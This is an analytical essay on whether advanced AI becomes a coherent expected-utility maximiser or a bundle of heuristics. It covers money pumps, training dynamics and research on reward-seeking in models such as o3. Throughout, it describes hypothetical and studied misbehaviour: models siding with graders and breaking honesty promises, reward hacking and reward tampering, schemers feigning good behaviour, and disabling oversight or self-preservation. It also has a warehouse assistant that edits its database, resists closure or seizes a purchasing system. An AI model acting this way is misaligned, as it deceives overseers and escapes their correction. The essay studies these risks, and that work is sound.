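| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good |
| Transitivity | An agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C |
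| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Independence | An agent that prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with A as one of the prizes to the same gamble with B in its place |

An agent satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if, for some utility function, it always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

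Continuity makes it possible to measure utilities on a scale where the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0. If the agent finds B exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, then B has a utility of 0.7. By independence, that gamble can replace B wherever B occurs. An even chance of B or the worst outcome is therefore as good as a 35% chance of the best outcome and a 65% chance of the worst, and its expected utility is also 0.35. Every gamble reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome.

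Breaking independence can also cost money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers a coin flip between B and C to a coin flip between A and C. If it starts with the flip between A and C, it pays to switch to the other flip. If it then wins B, it pays again to swap B for A. It ends up with what the original gamble would have given it, minus the fees.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses results like these to argue that sufficiently capable agents will look like expected utility maximisers, because agents that don't will waste things they want. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out the argument in three steps in *There are no coherence theorems*. The first premise is that an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another available strategy by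 the agent's own standards. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI won't choose dominated strategies. The conclusion is that such AI will be representable as maximising expected utility.

### Does every behaviour maximise something?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this conclusion rules out no behaviour. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, any behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates its actual history above every other. The academic, for example, might like paying the dean and going round in circles. Any bundle of heuristics can also be given a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent follows those heuristics and 0 to the rest.

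Shah is right that coherence alone doesn't imply goals in the ordinary sense. The coherence argument rules out any behaviour only if we restrict what utility can depend on. If utility depends only on the contract and the money the academic ends up with, no utility function fits her behaviour.

Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's argument as technically sound in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to draw such a connection is to ask how briefly a utility function can describe an agent's behaviour. A utility function that rewards an agent for following its rules has to contain all the rules, so it predicts nothing that the rules don't, but the short description "win the game" predicts thousands of a chess program's moves. If pressure to perform led to behaviour that a short utility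 function predicts well in new situations, Shah's objection would not apply.

Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that there is still pressure in this direction. A system that cares about some outcomes, however inconsistently, gets fewer of them because of its inconsistencies. If it can change itself, it has a reason to remove them, and it would probably end up pursuing similar outcomes more consistently. It would have no reason to start valuing its own rules. Her conclusion is more modest than Yudkowsky's, because other pressures may be stronger and a system that cares little about outcomes has little to gain.

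### Agents that have no preference

Thornley rejects the first step of the argument. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about exploitation, and he argues that no other theorem proves this step. His main counterexample is an agent with incomplete preferences.

Suppose a tenant has no preference between a flat by the sea and one in the city, and would still have none if the rent by the sea rose by €50. The two flats can't be equally good for this tenant, because the rent increase would then make the city flat preferable. The tenant swaps the flat by the sea for the one in the city, then swaps back at the higher rent, and now pays €50 more for the original flat.

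The academic strictly prefers each trade to refusing it. The tenant is free to refuse, and can avoid the loss by following one extra rule, which is never to take an option worse than one already given up. After moving to the city, the tenant would refuse the same flat by the sea at the higher rent. The tenant can therefore keep incomplete preferences without ending up worse off.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that avoiding dominated strategies requires a utility function. But the rule requires the tenant to remember earlier options, and each option given up limits what the tenant can accept later. After many choices, the tenant might behave almost as if they had a complete ranking, though the ranking would depend on which offers came first.

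### The cost of removing an inconsistency

The same rule would have protected the academic in the first pump. After giving up A for C, she would refuse B because she prefers A to B. A system can therefore respond to pressure by adding a rule, without working out a consistent ranking of everything.

Working out a ranking can take a lot of effort, since 100 options give 4,950 pairs to compare and 161,700 groups of three that could contain a cycle. If an inconsistency costs an agent $60 once in every thousand decisions, the average loss is 6 cents per decision, and removing the inconsistency is worthwhile only if that costs less. The agent may do better to learn more about the options instead. Removing one flaw can also make the results worse if it was offsetting another.

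A money pump usually needs someone to exploit the system's inconsistent preferences, and most tasks don't involve such a person. But a system can also waste effort without being exploited. For example, a coding agent might rewrite a function to make it faster, then clearer, then shorter, and end up with the original version. Pressure to perform would remove the common and damaging inconsistencies first, and many others may never be worth fixing.

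### Long tasks and reflection

Adding rules works less well on long and unfamiliar tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, with ten possible situations at each. If the right action depends only on the current situation, 200 rules are enough. But if it depends on the whole history, the last step alone has 10²⁰ cases, too many for any training run to cover. An agent that can predict the results of its actions and compare them with an aim doesn't need a rule for each case.

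This is a good reason to expect more general planning as developers train AI on harder work. However, a planner only needs a goal for the task at hand, which the user can supply. Pressure from long tasks therefore favours something like utility maximisation within a task much more than a single utility function for all tasks.

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo described another route, which he called value systematization. An agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, someone who values telling the truth, keeping promises and returning borrowed things may decide that these matter only as ways of treating people well. The broader value applies to cases that the old values didn't cover, and it can override the old values, for instance if a lie would be kinder.

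This is like fitting a curve to data. A simple principle won't match every earlier judgement, and the agent has to decide which mismatches to treat as mistakes. But people can check a curve against new measurements, and they have no such way to check whether a principle is the right extension of someone's values. Two agents could start with the same values and end up with different principles. Many people also reflect on their values without reducing them to one, so it isn't clear how far an AI would take the process. Ngo's account is based mainly on analogies with science and moral philosophy, and is speculative for AI.

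### What training selects for

Training can change an AI's behaviour without the AI reflecting at all. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training program makes the kinds of behaviour that scored well more likely. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) recommends describing language models by the computations that influence their actions, many of which are active only in certain contexts. One example is a robot's habit of grabbing any rubbish that appears in the middle of its view. Such patterns gain or lose influence during training, and some could be very general.

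A trait can spread even if the grader never rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form it is

change in average trait = covariance of reward and trait / average reward

For example, suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of attempts and succeeds in 60% of those, compared with 40% of the others. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44, and the covariance between thinking about the grader and reward is 0.12 − 0.44 × 0.2 = 0.032. If each attempt were weighted in proportion to its reward, the share that involve thinking about the grader would rise by 0.032/0.44, or about 7 percentage points, to 27%.

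A simulation of this used 512 prompts with 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden measure of quality, and the trait was only correlated with that quality. A trait became more common if its correlation with quality was positive and rarer if it was negative. General strategies can spread in the same way if they help on enough tasks.

### Siding with the grader

A model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to do what its developers intend behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believe. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and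 the users preferred single ones, while the other copy's documents reversed this. The researchers then compared how often each copy used double quotation marks:

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers them) − logit(rate when the users prefer them)

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers used documents because a capable model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may respond as if it were being tested. They also checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

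They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run, though the trend was stronger on some tests than others. Gaps between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did.

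| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The later version had broken the promise about as often before reading any documents, so the main change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty.

This is good evidence of a move from local rules towards a more general aim. A model that had only learned a rule like "use double quotation marks" would have no reason to change its style when its beliefs about the grader changed. By late in the run, the same kind of belief affected both trivial style choices and whether the model kept its word.

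But the general aim may itself operate only in some contexts. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model could follow habits that please users in ordinary chat and reason about graders only on tasks that resemble its training. They limited their measurements to coding. They measured whether behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader, not whether the model weighs all outcomes by a single utility function. Their measure doesn't distinguish a model that seeks high scores for their own sake from one that seeks them to protect some other aim from further training.

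Alexander Meinke, one of the researchers, separates reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming test but doesn't because it expects the grader to notice. The model is seeking reward but not hacking it, and it may behave differently when it thinks nobody is checking. The two can still reinforce each other. Højmark and colleagues found an average shift towards the grader's preference of 86 percentage points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to hack its rewards, compared with 33 in the original.

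Meinke thinks current models quite generally seek reward. However, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one person's course project on one model, so it doesn't refute the o3 results, but it does suggest that the effect depends on the model or its training.

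### Does varied training favour general strategies?

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed a mathematical framework for studying such changes. The framework, called trait selection decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, hypothesised that more varied training makes a model more likely to learn to seek reward.

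An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can make 1,200 practice attempts, divided equally among several environments. After n attempts in an environment, a rule specific to it succeeds with probability n/(n + 20). The model learns a general strategy more slowly, but practice in every environment contributes to it, so it succeeds with probability 1,200/(1,200 + 300), or 80%.

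| Environments | Attempts in each | Success with specific rules | Success with the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 86% | 80% |
| 15 | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| 60 | 20 | 50% | 80% |

Similarly, simple prediction rules do well with few examples because they have less to learn from each sample. Here the general strategy has the advantage because it pools what it learns.

In the more detailed toy model in *Physics of RL*, each attempt uses either reasoning about reward or a skill specific to the environment. Both can eventually reach perfect performance, and both improve faster with more use. Some of the learning carries over to similar environments. In simulations, reasoning about reward could start out much rarer than the specific skills and still take over if there were enough environments.

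This result assumes that reasoning about reward is more successful on average from the start, and that it carries over to other environments at least as well as the specific skills do. Either assumption could be wrong. Knowing that a grader rewards working programs doesn't help much if the model can't write one, but the toy model treats reasoning about reward and the skill of programming as separate. Readers of the post also pointed out that other general abilities, such as arithmetic, carry over well without involving reward. Varied training might equally favour careful planning or following the user's instructions, and variety alone doesn't determine which of these will spread.

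The o3 results can't settle this, because Højmark and colleagues compared versions that differed in how much training they had, not in how varied it was. To test the effect of variety directly, researchers could train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, with the same total computation, and measure how strongly each copy sides with the grader. *Physics of RL* proposes similar experiments on small models, where researchers could control how much a model benefits from reasoning about reward. Even if variety had the predicted effect, the general strategy might operate alongside the specific rules without replacing them, just as Leela's chess network combines looking ahead with a learned preference for safe moves.

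## What would the goals of an AI made of heuristics be like?

The goals of an AI made of heuristics would probably depend on the situation, so its behaviour in one setting would reveal little about its behaviour in another. It would have less reason to seek extreme power than an AI that plans everything around one open-ended goal. It could still be dangerous, because some of its heuristics may involve planning, and enough of them together could act much like a single-minded planner.

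Researchers disagree about what training builds inside an AI. To compare their views, suppose an assistant keeps a warehouse stocked. It orders goods, directs the robots that shelve them and takes instructions from a manager. In training, it ran thousands of simulated warehouses and received a reward each day if the stock database showed full shelves. The database was always right, and the manager always wanted full shelves. Now the assistant works in a real warehouse. The manager announces that the building will close in two months and tells the assistant to let the stock run down, a situation unlike any it met in training.

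### Planning towards a single objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it contains. A bottle cap is not an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything, even though its designer searched for a shape that holds water in. Training a neural network is also a search, and it can produce a network that does its own searching, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser. The network's objective may differ from the reward, because the objective only needs to have led to high rewards during training.

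At least three objectives would have earned the warehouse assistant the same rewards:

| Objective | Behaviour after the closure notice |
|---|---|
| Keep the shelves full | Keeps ordering, and may try to delay the closure |
| Keep the numbers in the database high | Lets the shelves empty and edits the database |
| Do what the manager asks | Lets the stock run down |

Developers can tell these objectives apart only in situations where the objectives lead to different actions. To create such a situation, they could enter a false number in the database, for instance, or ask for an empty shelf. But a capable planner might recognise the test and behave well so that nobody changes its objective.

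Whether training produces a planner at all depends partly on how varied the tasks are. In a toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, training has P units of effort to spend on N kinds of task, each of which requires completely different behaviour. It can spend f(x) units on a search ability that is worth x units on every task, and divide the rest among rules for each kind of task. The best x maximises

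(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². Then:

| Kinds of task | Contribution of search to each task | Contribution of specific rules to each task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 |

With ten kinds of warehouse, the assistant would rely almost entirely on ready-made rules, and with 200 it would rely on search alone. Real warehouses have a lot in common, so many rules would carry over, and it would take more kinds than this for search to take over.

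According to the model, training each AI on a narrow range of tasks should make planners less likely. Hubinger and colleagues also expect that penalising slow answers would favour ready-made heuristics. A preference for short programs would favour planners, since a short search procedure can produce complicated behaviour. Developers of the strongest systems have mostly trained general models that reason at length, rather than narrow ones that answer quickly.

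### Drives that training strengthens

Alex Turner argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that a reward, in the training methods the essay covers, strengthens the computations that led to it. When the warehouse assistant earns a reward, training strengthens patterns such as "if a shelf looks low, order more". It strengthens the thought "this will earn a reward" only if the assistant had that thought and it contributed to the result.

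An agent can therefore understand its reward without wanting it. If the warehouse assistant cares about full shelves and discovers a button that triggers rewards, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to care about the button instead of the shelves. TurnTrout's collaborator Quintin Pope pointed out that the assistant might still want to control the button to stop people from changing its values.

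Pope and TurnTrout developed these ideas into a theory of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as "shards", influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. For example, seeing a friend smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet up. Over time, this makes the person value friendship.

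A warehouse assistant of this kind might have one drive that responds to low shelves and another that responds to instructions. Suppose the drive to obey has a strength of 8 when the manager announces the closure and halves every week, while a low-stock alarm gives the drive to reorder a strength of 3. The assistant would ignore alarms for about ten days and then start ordering again. Someone who watched only the first week would conclude that it was obedient, and someone who arrived in the third would conclude that it was defying the manager, but both behaviors would come from the same two drives and not from a hidden objective.

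To predict how such an assistant will behave, developers have to test combinations of triggers, including old instructions together with new alarms. Once they find a combination that causes a problem, they can fix it fairly directly by training the assistant on that combination. TurnTrout recommends asking which computations each reward will strengthen, instead of looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise.

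TurnTrout also argues that values of this kind don't have to be perfect, because they steer the agent's planning and the agent doesn't search for ways to satisfy them to an extreme. This is plausible if the assistant considers only a few plans. If it compares thousands and picks the one its drives rate highest, the optimiser's curse applies again, because that plan is likely to be overrated.

In a later essay, TurnTrout withdrew the 2022 argument that agents would not think about reward early enough in training for such thoughts to become dominant, because language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. TurnTrout now gives a higher probability than in 2022 to AIs that seek reward for its own sake, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce them. A model would refute this prediction if, in varied situations, it chose reward without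 finishing the task over finishing the task without reward more than 70% of the time, and if it also tried to influence the reward signal itself. TurnTrout cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

The later versions of o3 that sided with their grader don't meet this standard, because that experiment didn't measure tampering, but they do make it less plausible that drives are purely local. People also disagree about how many training methods the original argument covers. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection by the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

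### A mixture of planning and habit

In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, Carlsmith describes a cleanly goal-directed AI as having something like a slot that holds its goal and a separate engine that works out how to achieve whatever is in the slot. In a messy one, the pursuit of goals emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and its goals are hard to separate from its skills and beliefs. Carlsmith thinks people are somewhere in between. They can reason through a task they have never seen before, but they also take a cookie on impulse because they walked past the jar.

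Even very advanced AI may still rely partly on heuristics. Explicit reasoning is more useful when an AI has to deal with many different environments, but habits are more useful when it has to act quickly in familiar ones. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, although those instincts might fail in another market. The chess network combines both on a small scale, since it looks ahead but also has a learned preference for safe moves.

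A messy warehouse assistant would probably reason about the unfamiliar parts of the closure, such as which supplier contracts to cancel, and follow habit for the rest. It might obey the manager overall but keep ordering slightly too much, because it learned to estimate the warehouse's needs at a time when empty shelves were always bad.

Messiness would make it harder for an AI to be what Carlsmith calls a "schemer", one that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer behaves well because it calculates that doing so will help it gain power. An assistant that obeys out of habit makes no such calculation, so it would keep obeying even when disobeying would gain it more power. Pretending to have different values may also lower an AI's performance if its values and skills are mixed together. Carlsmith imagines an animal lover who takes a job on a factory farm to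 earn money for animal charities. The animal lover would probably do the job worse than an equally able colleague who enjoys it, because horror and pity would distract him.

Developers can't repair an AI made of heuristics by changing one stored goal. They would have to retrain many habits, which might damage useful skills. They can test whether an assistant obeys purely out of habit by varying the consequences of disobeying. If the assistant follows the closure order when it believes the manager checks the shelves, but not when it believes nobody does, its obedience depends at least partly on a calculation.

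Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such methods cannot objectively measure how goal-directed a system is, whether they infer goals from behaviour or look for them in a model's internal states. But for many purposes, developers don't need an objective measurement. The claim that the assistant wants full shelves is useful if it predicts what the assistant will do in the next unfamiliar situation, and developers can check whether it does.

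### Would the assistant seek power?

The main argument for expecting AI to seek power is called instrumental convergence. Money, influence and continued operation help with almost any goal, so an AI that plans well may pursue them whatever its final goal is.

This incentive is stronger when the goal has no limit. Suppose the assistant normally keeps its shelves 98% full. It could take over the company's purchasing system and fill the shelves completely, but if the attempt fails, the company will shut it down and the shelves will be empty. If it cares only about this warehouse, the attempt is worthwhile only if the risk of failure is below 2%. If it wants as many full shelves as possible anywhere, and success would let it fill a thousand similar warehouses, the attempt is worthwhile even with a 99.9% risk of failure.

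In *Misalignment or misuse*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider the objection that an advanced AI might have no overall goal, only competing heuristics that activate in different contexts. Their main reply is that an AI more capable than people at practically all intellectual work would have to be able to plan, because planning is so useful in unfamiliar situations. Training that strengthens successful actions doesn't rule this out, since a network can learn to plan internally. They add that even if the AI didn't plan, training would select heuristics for their usefulness, and acquiring power is often useful.

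Their first reply is convincing for AI that handles long, unfamiliar tasks. But a planner can serve a drive that is active only for a while. The warehouse assistant might plan carefully to refill a shelf and never consider the company's purchasing system. Their second reply, which they support with a theorem by Turner and colleagues, is weaker. The theorem shows that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions, but a bundle of heuristics is usually not optimal for any simple reward function. Such a bundle would have a habit of seizing power only if something similar had worked in training, or if a habit like "get more storage space" carried over to larger opportunities.

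A large enough set of heuristics could also behave like an unbounded maximiser without containing one. Suppose the assistant has learned to order more when stock is low, find new suppliers when orders fail, raise money when it can't pay suppliers, and get around whatever blocks an order. Each rule is sensible in its usual context, but when the manager freezes the budget, following the rules in turn produces the same behaviour as an explicit plan to keep the shelves full no matter what. If this argument is right, whether the system contains a planner matters less than whether anything makes it stop.

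Rules with a built-in limit, such as "keep stock between 80% and 95%", are safer in this respect, but anyone who can falsify the stock readings can control the assistant. An explicit maximiser can be deceived too, but one that models the world broadly has more ways to notice the deception. If companies use AI to defend against scammers or rivals, they may have to give it more open-ended aims.

Some people make the stronger claim that having any preferences at all is enough for conflict with humans. If the assistant prefers full shelves even slightly and the manager wants them empty, they want incompatible things. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a related argument that doesn't rely on instrumental convergence. They argue that people can flourish only in very specific conditions, so most goals a powerful AI might have would be bad for them.

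Conflicting preferences don't have to lead to a fight, though. Buyers and sellers disagree about prices and still trade. In the purchasing example, the assistant with a limited goal leaves the system alone as long as the risk of failure is above 2%. If its abilities reduced that risk to almost zero, even the small improvement from 98% to 100% would be enough reason to interfere. The claim is therefore much stronger for an AI that could easily overpower people than for one that needs their cooperation. It also assumes that the AI has no preference for respecting the manager's decisions.

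Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that AIs that rely on context-dependent heuristics, or have limited goals, may be less inclined to seek extreme power. They suggest research on AI that follows heuristics without planning, but note that nobody has yet confirmed the benefit in complex environments.

### The case that language models have no drives of their own

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the argument that AI will seek power. Living things have to keep themselves alive, and natural selection has given them drives to survive and compete. A language model has no such history, and if the electricity fails, it stops and does nothing to restore the supply. Its goals come from its users, and companies select it for being useful.

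Heylighen also argues that no real intelligence could be governed by a single goal. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so a model can't compare them all. It has to filter out nearly all of them as irrelevant, which it learned to do from human writing, which is full of human values. A model planning a paperclip factory would therefore never suggest using people as raw material. Similarly, the warehouse assistant would not think of locking the manager in an office to prevent the closure.

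The calculation rules out an ideal reasoner, but not a planner that uses heuristics. Heylighen counts about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves in a chess game, yet chess programs play very well by examining a tiny fraction of them. These programs have learned which moves matter, and their only goal is to win, so a sense of relevance can exist without a mixture of human values. The assistant also doesn't need to list everything that could empty a shelf to notice an obstacle as obvious as the manager's order.

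Heylighen's argument is stronger for models that mainly imitate human text, because imitation makes bizarre plans less likely. But o3 broke promises to be honest, which suggests that reinforcement learning on difficult tasks can weaken this protection. A model without a survival instinct could also resist being switched off, because it can't finish its task once it is off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite cases in which models tried to disable oversight or preserve themselves, but caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

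### Does a simple theory of rationality describe real minds?

Richard Ngo, who proposed value systematization, described earlier, has asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it, but biologists can't do the same for fitness because an organism's fitness depends on nearly everything about it and its environment. Ngo calls the view that intelligence is like momentum "realism about rationality". People who hold this view tend to think that there is an ideal decision theory, that advanced AI will be an agent with clear goals, and that contradictory preferences are a serious flaw even when they cause no obvious harm.

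Ngo is sceptical of a general theory of intelligence, mainly because the intelligence of people, animals and neural networks is messy. A much smarter mind could still be a collection of loosely connected parts, and a description of its beliefs and goals might leave out a lot. Ngo admits that people cope well with problems evolution never prepared them for, which is evidence for a general theory. But animals can also thrive in new environments, and this doesn't mean that biologists can write an equation for fitness.

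The research on heuristics supports a mixed answer. Bias and variance have exact definitions, like momentum, but which rule has the lowest error depends on the details of the environment.

Even someone who agrees with Ngo can use ideal agents such as AIXI as models of AI. AIXI's defenders value it as a simplified picture of an AI much smarter than everything around it, though it is useless as a design because no computer can run it. It makes their assumptions explicit and lets them work out consequences, such as that AIXI would probably take control of its own reward. TurnTrout objects that trained systems don't become more like AIXI as they improve, because AIXI explicitly plans to maximise reward, while trained systems carry out what past rewards have strengthened.

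Given this objection, imagining an ideal agent is more useful for finding flaws in a safety plan than for showing that the plan works. If the plan relies on the warehouse assistant never realising that it can edit the database, an ideal planner would defeat the plan, and a capable enough real one might too. But an ideal planner that wanted to obey the manager would keep obeying until the closure, so developers who studied only ideal planners would never check whether the assistant starts ordering again after ten days.
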